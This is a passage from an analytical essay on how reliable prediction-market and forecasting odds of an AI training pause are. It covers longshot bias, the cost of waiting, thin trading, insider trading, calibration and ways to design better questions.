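However, those traders were betting on whether a statement would appear, not on whether it would lead to a halt, and most of their foresight came from leaks. Nothing similar is on record for the 2023 pause letter or the 2025 statement. If forecasters had expected the 2025 statement and thought it would help bring about a pause, they should have raised their forecasts on question 21270 beforehand, or at least lowered them more slowly than the passage of time alone would justify. Instead, they lowered them much faster than that between June and October.

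## How far these odds can be trusted

Some errors in these odds are unrelated to AI. On average, cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply, especially when traders have to wait a long time for their money. Most contracts on a halt have been cheap and slow to pay.

### Cheap contracts

Gamblers have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes, a pattern that economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it on Kalshi, where buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average between 2021 and April 2025. Their regression of profit on price implies that a Yes contract at exactly 10 cents is overpriced by about 1.4 cents, so it should pay out about 8.6% of the time. This correction is much smaller than the average loss suggests because the average includes many contracts at one or two cents, where an error of a single cent is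 half the price or more.

Those figures cover only the last ten days before a market closes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) uses Kalshi and Polymarket trades from all times before the deadline and finds a much larger error in politics, where prices are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month to run, the correction is to raise the odds to the power of 1.73. A price of 10 cents means odds of 1 to 9, which the correction turns into a chance of about 2.2%. This leaves out a second, usually smaller, adjustment for how often Yes wins overall.

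| Study | Contracts covered | What a 10-cent price would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Bürgi and colleagues | Kalshi, all topics, last ten days | 8.6% |
| Bürgi and colleagues | Kalshi, politics, last ten days | 8.3% |
| Le | Kalshi, politics, over a month to run | 2.2% |
| Le | Polymarket, politics, average over most horizons | 4.0% |
| Le | Kalshi, entertainment, over a month to run | 10.8% |

It is unclear how to correct the market price of a company pause, because Le has no category for technology. A 10-cent price could mean a 2% chance if traders treat a pause like a political event, but it needs almost no correction if they treat it like an Oscar.

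Polymarket's record also depends on how researchers average the results. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) studied 588 million trades up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, although the margin of error runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When every contract counted equally, the loss was 6%. When they grouped related contracts, such as those on each candidate in one election, and counted each group equally, these purchases gained 4%.

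That gain comes partly from sports, where cheap contracts did not lose money on average. In politics, they lost 16% when each contract is weighted equally and 46% when contracts are weighted by the money spent on them. In technology, they lost about 20% by either measure. At the political rates, Polymarket's AI safety bill contract, priced at 9 cents in June 2026, would have been worth between 5 and 7.5 cents.

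These corrections are averages over thousands of contracts and can be badly wrong for any one of them. For example, lowering Kalshi's June 2026 odds of 10% for a company pause would have made them less accurate, given what happened in August.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a contract on a halt has two years to run and trades at 10 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 3%. The trader can buy No for 90 cents. They think it has a 97% chance of paying a dollar, so their expected profit is 7 cents, or 7.8% over the two years, which is about 3.8% a year. A savings account at 4% would turn the same 90 cents into 97.3 cents with no risk, so the trader doesn't bet, and the price stays at more than three times their estimate. They would bet against a halt only if the price rose above 10.3 cents. A trader who could expect 10% a year from shares would wait until it reached about 20 cents.

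Waiting costs much less for people who think a halt is likelier than the price implies. Someone who puts the chance at 15% pays 10 cents for a contract they value at 15 cents, an expected gain of 50%, and has only 10 cents tied up. The sceptics therefore leave first, and the price drifts up.

Gebele and Matthes measured this cost in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026), using Polymarket contracts whose outcome was almost certain. For months in 2025, traders could pay about 96 cents to bet that Jesus Christ would not return that year, though few can have thought there was a 4% chance that he would. Across many such contracts, traders required an average return of 3% to 7% a year for locking up their money, depending on how it was estimated. At those rates, a contract on something impossible would still trade at 6 to 12 cents with two years to go. With seven months to go, it would trade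 at 2 to 4 cents, so the 9-cent price of the AI safety bill contract is consistent with traders believing the chance was 5% to 7%.

This correction overlaps with the one for cheap contracts, so applying both in full would overcorrect. Gebele and Matthes attribute 48% to 88% of the extra error in distant, near-certain contracts to the cost of waiting. They warn that their rates may be too high, because some contracts were probably less certain than they looked.

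Exchanges can reduce the cost by paying interest. Kalshi pays US customers who keep an average balance of at least $250 interest of 3.5% a year on the market value of their open positions. In the example above, that would add about 6.4 cents over two years if the price of No stayed near 90 cents. The trader's expected return would rise to about 7% a year, and betting against a halt would be worthwhile whenever Yes cost more than about 4 cents. Interest probably removed most of this bias from Kalshi's company-pause contract, which had only seven months left in June.

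Estimates of how much a long wait distorts prices differ widely. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) extends an earlier economic model and finds that an event with a true chance of 5% would trade at about 11 cents two years ahead. Maresca also reviews a 2013 study of the Intrade exchange, which found errors of 5 to 11 percentage points in markets with more than 100 days left. In Maresca's own simulation of 400 markets with ten AI traders each, a two-year wait raised the average pricing error by only 0.72 points, and paying interest on positions removed about 83% of that increase. AI traders may be more patient and consistent than people, so the simulation is better evidence that interest helps than that the distortion is small.

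Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so none of this raises their forecasts. That is one reason to expect a real-money price to be higher than a Metaculus forecast for the same distant event.

### Thin trading and play money

In a thin market, the price may reflect one person's opinion. Even Kalshi's contract on US inflation in May 2025, one of the most closely watched statistics in the country, had only $33.60 worth of Yes shares for sale at the best price. A slightly larger order would have raised the price by a cent, though raising it further would have meant buying another $3,336 worth at that higher price. ClearMarket recorded $4 of trades in the company-pause contract in a day in June 2026, and that contract's order book was probably much emptier than the inflation contract's.

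It was not unusually small by Kalshi's standards. The median contract studied by Bürgi and colleagues attracted $8,982 in total. Cheap contracts were overpriced at every level of trading, though slightly less so in the markets with more trading. Contracts priced at 10 cents were overpriced by about 2 cents in the least-traded fifth of markets and 1.3 cents in the most-traded fifth.

Trading volume may matter more for long-running questions. An analysis in Asterisk found that heavily traded markets were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days, as most contracts on a halt do. It also cites an example of what can go wrong without enough traders. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly COVID-19 markets that averaged $8,000 each. One, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes.

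Large bets are not necessarily well informed. Le found that in Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were squeezed further towards 50% than those in single-contract trades. The same comparison on Polymarket was inconclusive.

People betting play money have less reason to be careful because they can't lose their savings. At least one Manifold trader bet on a pause question partly to encourage a pause. But real-money markets haven't been shown to be more accurate. The Asterisk analysis could not compare the two because too few questions appeared on both kinds of site. It concluded that the big exchanges may be more accurate than older forecasting methods but haven't demonstrated it. Its author used to be chief technology officer at Metaculus and now runs an AI forecasting company, so he has competed with the exchanges in both jobs.

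Several of the play-money prices for a halt have only three or ten traders behind them, and they are weak evidence mainly because so few people are involved. Small numbers of traders may also explain why Manifold is less accurate than Metaculus on questions that appear on both.

### What company staff know

A company's staff know that training has stopped before anyone outside does. Anthropic's summer pause was mostly over by the time the company disclosed it. Kalshi bars staff of the four named companies from trading its pause contract.

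Enforcing such a ban is harder. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information in bets on prediction markets. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Adds Employment Checks, New Safeguards To Fight Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Kalshi is introducing employment checks. Kalshi will also consider extra controls on contracts that involve corporate information or whose outcome a small group could know early. A contract on an AI company's pause fits both descriptions. US law may also apply, since the federal regulator prohibits trading on confidential information taken in breach of a duty of trust, according to the law firm Dechert's guide *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

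There is some evidence that insiders trade anyway. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that in one group of markets, bets on unlikely outcomes won 52% of the time. In the last twelve hours before those markets closed, more of these bets won than lost. Skilled outsiders could account for some of these wins, since news often breaks shortly before a market closes.

The argument for letting insiders trade is that they make prices more accurate. If OpenAI's engineers had bought Yes when their training run stopped, the public could have learned of the pause from the price days before the announcement. Gizmodo notes that the exchanges have courted insiders for this "signal".

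The leak of the 2023 extinction statement on Manifold shows the limits of that argument. The price ended up right, and some outsiders correctly inferred that a statement was coming. But the insiders had a reason to hide what they knew, because they wanted to buy shares at a low price, and some filled the comments with jokes that made the high price look like a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading but unsure of the release date. This forecaster gave the statement a 55% chance of appearing by the end of May, bet on No and lost a sizable amount of mana. The Center for AI Safety, which was still collecting signatures and preparing for the press, wanted the market deleted, but Manifold declined. After such a leak, an organisation may well tell fewer people about its next announcement.

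Insiders can also drive other traders away. An outsider who suspects that the person selling No works at the company has good reason not to buy it. If enough outsiders leave, the price becomes less informative in the months when nobody has inside information. Some insiders can influence the outcome. A manager who held No shares could describe a pause as maintenance, or delay the announcement until after the deadline.

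Inside knowledge matters little for most uses of these odds. Staff may know that a training run stopped yesterday, but nobody at OpenAI in mid-2025 could have known that the company would pause in August 2026. Insider trading would mostly make the price more accurate in the final days, when the forecast is least useful for planning.

### Records on short-run questions

Forecasters have done fairly well on questions that settle within months. Metaculus's Brier score for 2021 was 0.108, far better than guesswork. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists. Bürgi and colleagues found that Kalshi's prices are good predictors overall and become more accurate as the deadline approaches. However, the Asterisk analysis found that accuracy on potentially useful questions at Kalshi and Polymarket improved until early 2025 but not afterwards,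 so progress may have stalled.

The accuracy of AI forecasters is harder to judge because results go out of date quickly. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six language models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On the more recent questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, which is better than the score of about 0.216 from always forecasting the overall share of Yes outcomes. But the models were from 2024 and 2025 and had only the text of each question, so the study is a poor guide to current AI forecasters, which can search for evidence. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, according to Asterisk.

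These scores can't be ranked against each other because the questions differed in difficulty. The problem is worse for rare events. If 3% of a set of questions end as Yes, someone who answers 3% to each will score 0.029, far better than any score above, without knowing anything about the individual questions.

### Why that record says little about a halt

Prediction-market odds are less accurate when the outcome is further away. Gebele and Matthes studied Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week. The average Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.032 with less than 30 days to go and 0.107 with more than 180. Adjusting for the cost of waiting barely changed either figure, so most of the difference comes from ordinary uncertainty about the future.

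The good track records also come mainly from recurring events such as elections, economic statistics and sports. A forecaster can look up how often the central bank has cut interest rates after a weak jobs report. No government has halted frontier training, so any base rate has to come from analogies such as nuclear power or cloning, and forecasters disagree about which of these is relevant. Forecasters also get little practice on such questions, because someone who gives a moratorium a 23% chance before 2034 may wait more than seven years to learn the outcome, and by then the lesson may be of little use.

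Studies of past prices have a related gap because they can only include contracts that have settled. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point out that their recent data therefore over-represent markets that settled quickly. Maresca notes that, as of February 2026, no market lasting more than about a year and a half had both opened and settled since the exchanges began paying interest.

Too few questions about halts have settled to show whether the odds are calibrated. Calibration means that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, and checking it takes many events. By the start of 2026, at least six questions on company slowdowns, joint commitments and US limits on training had ended as No. Those results are consistent with low odds, but also with much higher ones. If each of the six had really had a 39% chance of Yes, there would still have been a 5% chance of six straight Nos.

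If n independent questions each have a chance p of ending as Yes, the chance that all of them end as No is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% only once there are 29 questions for p = 10%, or 59 for p = 5%. Questions about halts are far from independent, because they concern the same few companies and governments over the same years, so even more would be needed. The pauses of 2026 cannot establish that the odds were too low, since several came from similar incidents within four months.

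### Why a flawed number can still be useful

In June 2026 Kalshi's traders put the odds of a company pause at 10%, under written rules and with a deadline, so anyone can compare that forecast with what OpenAI did in August. Because the rule was written down, people can also argue about whether it was too broad. A columnist who calls a moratorium "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Researchers could measure the biases described above because exchanges record each trade and outcome, whereas nobody keeps such records of columnists' predictions.

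Readers can also use public odds to correct expert opinion. Asterisk gives an example from June 2025, when many Middle East specialists dismissed the prospect of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme. Prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and it later emerged that bombers were already on their way. Some traders may have had inside information, and one success proves little, but a reader who saw both the odds and the specialists' views would have been better prepared than one who saw only the latter.

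This defence depends on somebody keeping the record, which is missing for Kalshi's price in the weeks just before OpenAI paused.

### Better questions

Much of the confusion over company pauses came from judging a weekend's interruption and a six-month halt by the same rule. A set of linked questions could separate them. The first could cover any announced safety pause in training, the second a pause on all runs above a stated amount of computation, and the others such a pause lasting at least 30 days or at least six months. Each question would be stricter than the last, so the odds should fall at every step. The size of each drop would show how much of the headline figure came from brief or minor pauses, and there would be less to dispute at settlement.

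Interest on stakes would reduce the cost of waiting if the exchange paid it on every market. Polymarket pays 4%, but only on selected long-running markets. Gebele and Matthes warn that paying interest selectively could make other long contracts less attractive, because a trader can hold both Yes and No in a rewarded market and collect the interest almost without risk.

Another remedy is to ask when the first halt will begin and offer a list of periods, with "none before 2030" as the last answer. On Polymarket, traders can convert part of their bets against several answers back into cash before the question settles. With three answers, for example, a No on each of the first two is worth one dollar plus a Yes on the third. With eight answers, this could reduce an 8-cent distortion from waiting to little more than 1 cent. The benefit is less certain in practice, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe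 found that low-priced contracts lost at least as much money in markets with this feature.

Money could fix most of the problem of thin trading. A foundation or government that wanted reliable odds of a moratorium could pay for a market maker, so that a sceptic who had studied the subject could place a bet large enough to be worth the effort. Exchanges could also publish the number of traders and the size of the best offers next to each price, so that readers don't trust a $4 market as much as a heavily traded election market. The most useful change for the problem of inside knowledge would be to require companies to disclose a pause within a few days, which would shorten the period in which only their staff know about it.

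A forecasting site could build a track record by asking every quarter, in the same words, whether each of five leading companies will announce a pause on its largest training runs. That would produce 20 settled answers a year and 60 in three years, about the minimum for testing a 5% forecast if the answers were independent. Because they are not, the test would take longer than three years. The quarterly odds would also show how forecasters responded to each new incident, law or open letter.
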